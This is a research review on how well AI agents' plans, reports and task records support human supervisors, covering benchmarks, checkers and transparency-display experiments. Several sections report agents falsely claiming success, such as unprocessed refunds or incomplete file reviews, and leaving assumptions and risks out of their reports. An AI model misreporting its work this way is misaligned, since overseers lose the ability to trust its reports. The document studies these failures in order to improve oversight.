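In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues measured the first failure directly. Three language models each chose a type of plan, wrote out the plan, and worked through the task one action at a time with the plan in view. A rule-based program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. It counted a run as following the plan only if every step it could check occurred in the stated order, with other actions allowed in between.

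| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

On the household tasks, Gemma kept to 50% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 5% of those with six or seven. A longer plan has more steps to miss, but that explains only part of the drop. If Gemma had been equally likely to follow each step, whatever the plan's length, it would have kept to about 36% of the longer plans.

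These rates are rough. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, their agreement with the program was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35), so whether a run followed its plan is partly a matter of interpretation. Departing from the plan can also be the right decision, for example if the agent finds a page that lists every price at once. It becomes a problem for oversight when the record still shows the old plan.

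Developers can reduce the problem by having software give the agent one step of the plan at a time. A program that split each household task into subgoals and assigned them in order raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 84%. The program also planned differently, so the gain may not all come from following the plan. Even with the program, the agent completed every step in only 37% of tasks before it ran out of its allowance, so the record still has to show which steps are done.

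### Success that didn't happen

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. An agent might tell a customer that it had processed a refund when the database showed none. In the airline and retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success at the end of 45–48% of failed runs. Because most runs succeeded, this was about 10% of all airline and retail runs.

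In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, but there was only one such set of tasks, and it may have differed in other ways. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps, coding agents that reported an explicit status claimed success in 76% of failures, although they used much older models.

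A supervisor usually needs to know how often a job is unfinished when the agent says it is done. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that pursue cases on behalf of patients, agents clearly claimed completion in 717 final summaries. Of these, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome.

More recent models have the same problem on demanding jobs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, did not mention the unread files in 213, and admitted to them in 152. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%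 of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that most agents never reported a small coding task as done after taking a shortcut. How often agents do this depends on the job, so a builder can't take the rate from a published benchmark.

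An agent could also misreport its work deliberately, but a builder can compare a claim with the evidence without knowing what the agent intended.

### Assumptions that stay out of the record

An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks, including failures, decisions and risks. A language model scored 92.7% when it read the full context of the work, but only 52.0% when it read just the agent's reports. The agents scored 93.6% when asked the questions, so anyone who knew to ask could have learned the missing facts from them.

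In one task, the agent noticed that its change could cause a server error when certain users changed their password and then visited from another device. Its reports did not convey this condition.

A structured summary alone did worse than the reports, at 45%, though it was less than half as long. Shared records are also structured summaries, so they may have the same weakness. However, the readers in this study were language models, and people might do better or worse.

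Xu and colleagues found that adding a brief mention of the missing fact to a report did not change scores either, but adding the supporting details raised them by 19 percentage points. For example, "Prices vary by day" only mentions the issue, while "Used Tuesday's price of $25 for all four visits" gives the family a specific assumption they can correct.

Some assumptions come from the request itself. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) discusses a user who asks an agent to cancel a reservation. The request assumes that only one reservation fits the description. If the agent finds two, it may cancel one only after it has seen evidence that settles which one the user meant, asked the user, or disclosed its doubt while the cancellation can still be undone. The same standard would work for the assumptions in a record.

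Agents differ greatly in how often they disclose such gaps. In *MExAS* (2026), agents searched large collections of documents. In 184 of 200 runs, OpenAI's Codex gave no sign that its search might be incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged that possibility in 72 of 100 runs.

### What a probe can find

The fourth failure concerns the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from these numbers, using many examples where they know the right answer. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are fitted during training, and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the answer in a form that is easy to extract.

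In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues used probes on Qwen3.5 models solving formal planning puzzles (*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*). Each model saw a proposed answer and judged whether it was valid. The models' own judgements had an accuracy of 0.50, while the probe reached 0.66. How often the two differed can be calculated from the published figures.

| | Model's judgement right | Model's judgement wrong |
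|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

The gap was widest on puzzles about what an action would change. The probe was right on 88% of these puzzles, and in 45% of cases it was right while the model was wrong.

This bears only indirectly on a displayed record, because the models judged supplied answers and did not report on the state of a long job. The researchers also trained the probe on correct answers, so it may have learned a pattern that has no influence on what the model writes. The result therefore doesn't show that the models knew the answer and withheld it. A probe that is wrong a third of the time would also be a poor source for correcting a record.

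In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information controls behaviour. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with walls, a key and a door. When they replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, its next move followed the new text. Editing the model's activations had much less effect. In three of the failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk into it, so an accurate entry about the state doesn't guarantee a sensible action.

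The written reasoning was also an incomplete account of the decision. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the text. Where the model announced its choice, the preference had usually settled hundreds of words earlier. Some of what a supervisor reads as deliberation may therefore come after the decision. Smyth and colleagues also cite work showing that explanations can omit what drove an answer, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and others. If the family asks the agent why it chose a price, they would need to check that answer too.

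### Take the state from the logs

A builder can fill in the state from the commands the agent ran and the results they returned, ignoring the agent's summary of them. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that does this while the agent works. A fixed program copies messages, commands and outputs from the session, and a second language model then links each claim to the actions, files and tests that support it. Copying requires no interpretation, but linking does, so the reviewer can open the original material behind each link. Kim and colleagues warn that the software may not intercept every tool the agent uses.

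An agent's result can be wrong even when its log is complete. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew their cases, agents declared 1,074 jobs finished. In 393 of these, the agent had saved a wrong value and a tool had correctly confirmed saving it. A record built from the log would list the step as done, so someone has to compare the value with the requirement to catch the error. Checking the final state also helps, as with the restaurant cart that held two items when the log listed three.

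### Attach evidence to each requirement

Evidence can be genuine and still not support the claim. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the old version. In another, an agent ran a 19-millisecond test of a plugin with a simulated client and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it.

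Yang and colleagues therefore propose that each claim should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record, and what remains unchecked. For example, a screenshot of a $35 ticket for Saturday 6 June supports the price for that day but not for the other three visits. Including these details makes weak claims easier to spot, but it can't reveal a requirement that nobody listed. It also depends on someone opening the evidence, and a ticked requirement alone can mislead supervisors.

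### Have a separate process compare plan and execution

A separate checker can test an agent's claim that a job is finished. In *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. It declared the job done after entering 8, but a checker inspected the cells and kept the task open until all 21 were there. In *Omni-Decision* (2026), the check comes earlier. An independent critic examines each tool result before it enters the record of evidence, and the planning component can't write to that record.

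Checkers do worse when they only read an account of the work. Advani asked five language models to tell false successes from real ones. The best model rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) likewise found that coding agents asked to review work "barely tell right from wrong".

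A newer model with better instructions did much better. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the log, using a list of common errors as a guide. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Those figures fell to 60% and 79% when they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. The people who labelled the claims may have made some of the same mistakes as the model, which would make both results look better than they are.

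Even the better version missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. Such a checker also can't flag a problem when the report matches the log but the agent misunderstood the task. If the checker uses the same model as the agent, it may well misunderstand the task in the same way.

### Change an assumption and run the task again

Repeated runs can show what an agent's behaviour depends on, including whether it uses what it has written in the record. The builder changes an entry in the record instead of the request, lets the agent continue, and compares the results. If the builder changes the family's residence in the record to Tacoma and the agent still charges the non-resident price, it probably isn't using that entry. *Project Ariadne* (2026) does the same with reasoning, replacing one step with a contradictory one and rerunning everything after it.

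Agents vary from run to run, so one rerun isn't enough. Suppose an agent that uses the entry changes the adult price in 90% of reruns, while an agent that ignores it happens to produce a different price in 20%. Starting from even odds, one rerun with a changed price raises the probability that the agent uses the entry to 82%. If the price changes in all of three reruns, the probability rises to 99%.

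The results can be hard to interpret when the new text is also a bad argument. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave a model 400 choices between two actions, each with a plausible but wrong reason for choosing the worse one. The original model followed the wrong reason 82% of the time, so the text strongly influenced its choices. After being trained to judge actions, it did so 28% of the time. That could mean the model had learned to reject bad reasons, or that written reasons had less effect on its choices. Removing the reasons lowered the trained model's accuracy from 86.5% to 80.75%, so they still had some influence. Changing a neutral fact, such as where the family lives, avoids much of this ambiguity.

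Rerunning a long job takes a lot of time and compute, and a builder needs a safe copy of the environment if the agent can buy tickets or delete files. The result may also stay the same even though the agent used the changed entry, for example if residents get no discount on the chosen day. The test can't expose an assumption missing from the record, because there is no entry to change.

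## Experiments with automated teammates and vehicles

Long before language models could operate a web browser, researchers tested whether people supervise a machine better when they can see its goals, reasoning and predictions. In several experiments, they included wrong advice and counted how often people rejected it. This makes the experiments useful evidence of how a shared record might affect oversight, though the machines were much simpler than today's agents.

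### Defending a base with unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, and Plan A was wrong in three of every eight.

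*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes displays that built on one another. The first showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped diagram of factors such as speed and coverage. The third added notes on what the agent was unsure of, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

| Display | Good advice accepted | Wrong advice caught | Right decisions overall |
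|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The rates in the first row are calculated from the improvements that Bhaskara reports. The last column is the average of the two rates, weighted by the number of good recommendations (five) and wrong ones (three).

Reasons helped people with both kinds of advice. The notes on uncertainty hardly changed how often people accepted good advice, but they raised the catch rate by another 14 percentage points.

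The agent's mistakes may have been easier to catch because they came from failing to account for outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. Participants received messages of this kind before each mission, so those who saw what the agent had considered could notice what it had left out. Similarly, the aquarium family can check "not Washington residents" because it knows where it lives.

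Another early success was less robust. Wright and colleagues (2016) had people guide a convoy through a simulated town while an agent suggested route changes. When the agent gave a reason for a suggestion, such as dense fog, people accepted fewer of the wrong suggestions and rejected no more of the good ones. The benefit disappeared when the message also included how old the information was, which was hard to interpret. In a second experiment, people also had information about both routes. Reasons then helped little, and they seemed to worsen the decisions of people who described themselves as prone to complacency.

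### More good advice accepted, but no more errors caught

Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments with a similar task. Participants choose which of two unmanned vehicles should do a mission. They compare travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot each vehicle, and adjust for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender suggests one of the two vehicles.

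A simple display shows how much weight the Recommender gave to each criterion. A more detailed display also shows which vehicle it rated better on each criterion and how it calculated the scores. If the Recommender overlooked the rain, the rain symbol is missing from its graph, so a participant can find the error by comparing the graph with the map.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students completed 100 missions with each display, and the Recommender was right 75% of the time. With the fuller display, they accepted more of the correct advice but did not catch more of the wrong advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general.

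The title can still say that accuracy improved because of how the experiment measured it. Let H be the share of good advice that people accept, and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. Signal detection theory separates their ability to tell the two apart (d′) from their leaning towards agreement (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, and a negative c means that people lean towards agreeing. If a better display raises H from 80% to 90% while F stays at 30%, d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.81, a clear improvement, and c moves from −0.16 to −0.38. People now reject fewer good plans, but they still catch only seven in ten wrong ones, so the display hasn't helped a supervisor whose main job is to catch errors.

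*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found much the same. In its first experiment, 73 students worked with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. The fuller display raised acceptance of good advice from 88% to 92%, but it did not improve the catch rate for bad advice, which was, if anything, highest with the simple display. Acceptance of good advice rose again in a second experiment with 88 students. Across the two experiments, the fuller display did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

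Both experiments also let people choose between the two displays, mission by mission. Tatasciore and colleagues hoped that people who had asked for the details would study them more carefully. Participants chose the fuller display on only about 40% of missions, mostly the ones they expected to be hard, and having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate. In the first experiment, 12 of the 73 participants never chose the fuller display. If a record keeps its evidence one click away, people may often leave it unopened, as these participants did even though the click carried no penalty.

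It is unclear whether people check automated advice more carefully when more is at stake. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked the advice more and caught more errors when a mistake cost them more of their bonus, but a similar penalty made no difference in their own experiment. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) also examined this question.

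Other results also show no improvement in the catch rate. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people accepted 71% of an aid's wrong recommendations, and an explanation did not change that rate. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which a more transparent display lowered the catch rate.

Mercado and colleagues may have got a different result because their agent was wrong more often, in three missions out of eight, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023) that supports this explanation. Participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. The fuller display helped them catch errors when the advice was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable.

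The kind of check required may also matter. Mercado's participants could catch an error by remembering a message, while the Australian students had to compare symbols and numbers across two parts of a screen. People probably skip such comparisons more often, especially if the advice is usually right. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation matters more.

### Speed, workload and trust

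A fuller display could slow people down or tire them, but these experiments found little sign of that.

| Experiment | Decision time | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | No change | No change | Higher with reasons and uncertainty than with the plan only |
| Wright and colleagues, convoy | No change | No change | No clear change |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Faster | Lower | Higher |
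| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | No change | Not compared | Not compared |
| *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* | Not compared | Not compared | Higher (5.5 against 5.0 out of 7) |

Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled their group's experiments with this task. Overall, the fuller display made people faster and more accurate, lowered their workload and raised their trust.

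Faster decisions and lower workload are welcome if the display makes checking easier, but they could also mean that people checked less because the advice looked well founded. The shift towards agreement suggests that this was part of the reason. Higher trust is similarly ambiguous. In the experiment on hostile intentions, explanations made people trust the aid more, but they accepted its mistakes just as often as they did without explanations. A designer who tests a record by asking supervisors how much they trust the agent could therefore get encouraging answers even if the record does not help them catch mistakes.

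### Seventeen experiments across several fields

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched 1,575 papers and found 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems in safety-critical work. About half were military, and the rest included aviation, driving and nuclear power. The overall trend favoured transparency, with considerable variation:

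- **Situation awareness:** nine experiments measured it. Some found an improvement and others found no effect.
- **Workload:** only two found an increase. The others that reported it found no change or a reduction.
- **Response time:** people responded faster in some experiments, more slowly in at least one, and at the same speed in others.
- **Performance:** results were generally better when people judged an agent's proposals or could step in, and weaker when they only watched.

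Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments, which tested licensed nuclear operators on a simulated plant, are the most instructive case for long agent runs. In two of the experiments, the displays showed what individual automatic controllers were doing, beside the equipment they controlled. Operators responded faster to faults and reported less workload.

In a third experiment, an agent-like program started up the whole plant while the operators monitored it. Separate screens showed which step the program was on, what it had done and what it would do next. Operators with these screens responded to faults no better than operators without them, noticed fewer irregularities in the plant and checked its condition less often.

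Those screens resemble the trace of a modern agent, and they may have drawn the operators' attention away from the plant and toward the program's activities. If so, a supervisor who spends ten minutes following an agent's steps could do worse than one who spends the time checking its result. But this is only one experiment, and the separate screens differed from the earlier displays in more than one way.

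Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or members of the public rather than people who do the job, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Later work by van de Merwe's group used professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 34 ship navigators interpreted what an automatic collision-avoidance system was doing. According to the dissertation that includes this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected their situation awareness and performance but not their workload. Supervising a system requires understanding it, but testing whether people understand a system is different from testing whether they catch its mistakes.

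### Sharing a mental model with a machine

The theory behind these displays is that seeing an agent's reasons gives people an accurate mental model of it, which helps them decide when to rely on it. Bhaskara points out that none of the experiments in her review directly tested the first step. They changed the display and measured people's decisions, but did not measure their mental models.

The closest experiment was by Selkowitz and colleagues (2016), who paused a simulation to quiz people about a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better when the display added the outcomes it expected. They did no better when the display also showed the robot's uncertainty. But the quiz measured their grasp of one situation, and they did not have to decide whether to accept the robot's advice.

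Researchers who try to measure a shared mental model with a machine have to decide whose models to compare. The 2022 review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* concludes that a lack of effective measures is holding the field back. Of the attempts described earlier, one linked shared models to trust but relied on participants' own ratings of how well the models matched, and the spacecraft-landing experiment compared only verdicts.

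Agreement with an adviser is a poor guide to oversight. If the adviser is right a share r of the time, the rate of agreement is

A = rH + (1 − r)F

If a fraction r of the advice is good, a supervisor who accepts all the good advice and none of the bad agrees exactly r of the time. Anyone who agrees more often must be accepting some bad advice, so above r, more agreement means worse supervision.

Even an agreement rate equal to r can be misleading. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, the aid was right 87% of the time and people agreed with it 87% of the time, which looks like perfect judgement. Yet they accepted 71% of its wrong recommendations, so they must also have rejected about 11% of its correct ones for the two rates to match.

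Sharing knowledge of what each party does well may be more useful. *Interaction of Thoughts* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a person and an AI divide up a set of images to label. The system stores triples, each consisting of a team member, a type of task and how well that member performs it. The person and the AI each propose a way to group the images by difficulty. They then negotiate over several rounds, and the system assigns each group to whichever of them is better at it.

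Suppose an AI labels 95% of daytime images correctly but only 60% of night-time ones, and a person labels 85% of each correctly. With equal numbers of each, the AI alone would score 77.5% and the person alone 85%. If the AI labels the daytime images and the person labels the night-time ones, they would score 90% together.

In the experiment, dividing the work this way significantly improved accuracy and saved time, and people came to better understand the AI's abilities and their own. The merged models were the person's and the AI's views of who is good at which tasks. The result supports the system as a whole but doesn't show that the convergence of these views caused the gains, because a person and an AI who agreed on the wrong division of labour would have converged just as much and performed worse.

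### Knowing when the system errs

The triples describe where each party fails, which is useful in itself. He et al. credit Bansal et al. with the idea of an AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. The boundary's properties affect people's mental models of the AI and how efficiently they work with it. A boundary such as "it guesses when it can't find a price" should be much easier to learn than one that depends on five conditions at once or shifts from run to run.

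Knowing when a system is likely to fail is different from knowing how reliable it is overall. He and colleagues give the example of a fatal crash in which the driver, relying on an automated car in bright light, did not know that the system could not tell a white truck from a white sky. Knowing the car's average reliability would not have helped the driver decide when to watch the road.

The same holds for a supervisor with limited time. An agent might fill in 100 prices and get 10 wrong, with eight of the errors among the 20 prices it estimated. A supervisor who has time to check 20 prices and picks them at random will find two errors on average. One who knows that the estimates are less reliable can check those instead and find eight, with no more time or knowledge of prices.

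A warning about risk is less useful if it doesn't identify what to check. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, about half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant it was right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively. When it was only somewhat confident, they caught more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the good advice, took longer and found the work harder. They became more suspicious without getting better at telling good advice from bad, and overall they did no better than students who never saw the labels. The fuller display didn't help them use a low-confidence warning either, although it gave them the reasons to examine.

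In an older study with a more encouraging result, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots advice about ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots who also saw the system's current level of confidence followed less of the wrong advice. But when the system's confidence was low, it was right only 25% of the time, so if there were two options, doing the opposite would be right 75% of the time. In the student experiment, doing the opposite of "somewhat confident" advice would have been right only 40% of the time.

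So a confidence label is enough only when it marks advice that is usually wrong. More often, the advice is doubtful but probably right, and supervisors need to know what to check. The aquarium family can do little with "moderately confident in the saving", but if they read "the child's ticket is an estimate", they know which price to look up.

### What changes with language-model agents

These experiments gave the supervisor advantages that someone overseeing a language-model agent lacks. The vehicle tasks had only two options, so a participant who rejected Plan A had the right answer in Plan B. A family that rejects the agent's figure of $60 still doesn't know what the passes would save. The researchers had also defined the best vehicle in advance with a formula, whereas an open-ended task may have no single right answer until somebody decides what matters. The best answer about the aquarium,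 for example, depends partly on whether the family cares about weekend or average prices.

The tasks were also short and well practised. Everything relevant to a mission fitted on one screen, and the Australian participants had at most 25 or 30 seconds to decide. After training, they completed 150 or 200 missions and were told after each one whether they had been right, so they had a good chance to discover how the Recommender went wrong. Someone who reviews an agent's overnight run may face hundreds of steps and may never find out that a result they accepted was wrong. If even the students caught no more errors with a fuller display, showing a supervisor more of a long trace is unlikely to help. The supervisor may also have to learn the agent's error pattern from records of past runs, because they see too few confirmed mistakes in their own reviews.

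The biggest difference may be that a language-model agent's record can omit a factor without leaving a visible gap. The vehicle displays had a fixed place for every relevant factor, so a gap appeared when the Recommender overlooked one. The reasons shown to Mercado's participants were also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas a language-model agent can misreport its reasons. Nobody lists in advance every assumption such an agent might make, so if it never considers where the family lives, its record may have no blank space to show that residency is missing.

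## Experiments with supervisors of language-model agents

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran the most direct test of a shared task representation so far in the last of their three studies. Supervisors reviewed an agent's work with and without an explicit list of its requirements and assumptions. With the list, they found errors faster and were more confident in their judgements, but did not catch more of the errors. Trials of other displays have produced mixed results, partly because the trials differ in what they compared and in how often the agent was wrong.

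### Assumptions that nobody noticed

The first study shows how much people miss with an ordinary trace. Twelve employees of a large technology company each gave Magentic-UI three jobs at once: the aquarium question, the list of tuna appetizers and the restaurant order mentioned earlier. Although they could step in and try again, five of ten completed attempts at the appetizer list and one of nine at the restaurant order produced wrong results, in addition to the ten wrong answers about the aquarium.

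Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked answers generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so an answer based on non-resident prices could still count as correct. Only two participants noticed that the agent had chosen those prices. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Three participants noticed that the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

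People who noticed a problem didn't always act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway. Another knew that the recipe list was one short but thought five recipes were probably enough, which may be a sensible decision for someone choosing a dinner.

### Flowchart, cited summary or specification

The second study tested three ways to shorten the trace: the flowchart and the specification described earlier, and a short summary with citations to screenshots. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, reviewed finished runs and decided whether each result was correct. They could also answer that they had too little information to tell, which the researchers counted as a right answer on some tasks.

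| Design | Wrong results caught | Correct results judged correctly | Average time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The specification had the highest catch rate, but each design had its own three tasks, two with a wrong result and one with a correct result. The catch rates therefore compare three different pairs of errors, and the flowchart's pair may have been harder to spot. People also spent about a third longer with the specification, which could explain some of its lead.

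The full trace was available with every design, and participants consulted it eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. Because nobody worked from the trace alone, the study can't show whether any of the designs is better than the trace agents already provide.

### The list against the ordinary trace

The third study made that comparison with twelve employees who hadn't taken part before. Each reviewed eight finished runs, four with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface. The new interface kept the trace and added the requirements and assumptions, a brief cited summary, highlighted evidence, and links between all of these. Half of the results in each condition were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two conditions. Participants had about five minutes for each result. They said whether it was correct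 (yes or no) and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

Participants judged 73% of the results correctly with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't say how many errors people caught in each condition, but their other figures make it possible to work this out. They report the average time and confidence for each kind of judgement, and only one set of counts reproduces the overall averages. With the ordinary trace, for example,

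(13 × 270.79 + 11 × 251.85 + 2 × 151.31 + 22 × 208.39) / 48 = 232.87 seconds,

which is exactly the published average. One more caught error and one more false rejection would give 232.08 seconds instead.

The counts below are this reconstruction. The figures in brackets are the published averages for confidence.

| Judgement | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result caught | 13 (3.54) | 13 (4.23) |
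| Wrong result accepted | 11 (3.64) | 11 (4.82) |
| Correct result accepted | 22 (5.05) | 24 (4.71) |
| Correct result rejected | 2 (1.50) | 0 |
| Judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results in both conditions. Accuracy rose only because false rejections fell from two to none, and participants had very little confidence in those two rejections, averaging 1.5 out of 7.

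The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a result were much more confident when it was correct (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). A supervisor could have used their lower confidence as a signal to check again. With the new interface, people were about as confident in the errors they accepted (4.82) as in the correct results they accepted (4.71).

People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. This time saving would help someone who reviews many runs a day, as long as they don't also stop double-checking.

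### How far to trust the result

All of these figures are imprecise. With 24 wrong results per condition, the true effect on the catch rate could be a rise or a fall of more than 25 percentage points. The estimated effect on confidence in missed errors is large, at 0.85 standard deviations, but its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect may be close to zero. The interval for the effect on the time taken to catch an error includes the possibility of no effect.

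The researchers wrote the entries by hand, following what the agent had reported. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark beside that requirement. These false check marks may be one reason why confidence rose. The flaw is realistic, since an agent that fills in its own record would make the same mistake, but it means that the trial tested a list of the agent's claims. A list that takes its entries from the agent's logs, or has a separate program check them, might do better. However, the researchers also chose and highlighted the evidence by hand, and software might do that less well.

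Two features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Participants could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which would make catch rates similar across displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. The tasks also came from a benchmark, so participants couldn't check the agent's assumptions against their own home address or plans. Some said the assumptions would be more useful in their own work.

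The participants all worked for one company and had used agents before, so people with less experience might respond differently. Because the trial also changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of the list.

The three studies also didn't measure convergence, or how accurately participants understood the run. The catch rate alone can't show whether the list failed to change what people understood, or improved their understanding without improving their judgement. These two problems would call for different remedies.

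### A workflow graph that did help

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much more encouraging result with Trace2Flow, which turns the log of a finished run into a graph of the operations and the data passed between them. Twenty people who used agents at least weekly reviewed runs with and without the graph. In both conditions, they could see the original prompt, a checklist of completed steps and the agent's output. With the graph, they could also inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

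Supervisors judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and in 7 of 23 without it. The graph helped more with some errors than with others.

| What went wrong | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
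| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews again along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. One participant saw two branches leading to two sheets and realised that there should have been a third. The fictional place didn't change the shape, because the agent had screened the CV in the right order but got one fact wrong. For the aquarium request, a similar graph could show that the agent never looked up resident prices.

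This trial also measured understanding. Participants with the graph recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and correctly answered 82% of questions about the process, compared with 57%. These scores measure accuracy rather than convergence. Understanding and judgement both improved with the graph, but the trial doesn't show that one caused the other.

Accuracy also varied with how people used the graph. When they compared sources, for instance by checking the prompt against the output, they judged the run correctly in 17 of 23 sessions. Both participants who looked only at the graph judged it incorrectly. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so these figures don't show how much a less careful person would gain from doing so.

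Part of the gain over the requirements list may come from seeing any of the agent's process, because Wu and colleagues gave that comparison group much less information than the ordinary Magentic-UI trace contains. Every run also contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the trial could not measure false rejections. The graph may have made people more suspicious as well as better informed.

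### Showing what should change and what should stay the same

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that comes even closer to a shared task representation. Its system, TaskVM, shows three columns for each part of a task: the value the user wants, anything the agent must leave alone, and the value now on the screen. If the user postpones a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the announcement should change, but a flight that is already booked should not. The user can edit the first two columns, and a separate program checks the screen before the system marks the task as done.

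In a trial, 37 people each supervised agents through both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window. The researchers replayed recorded runs so the agent did the same things in both conditions. Partway through, something unexpected happened, such as another person changing a record, and the participant had to step in.

| Measure | Chat window | TaskVM |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.36 | 5.54 |
| Feeling of control over recovery, out of 7 | 4.63 | 5.56 |
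| People who rolled back at least one action | 2 | 11 |
| Questions about the task's state answered correctly | 44 of 60 | 56 of 66 |
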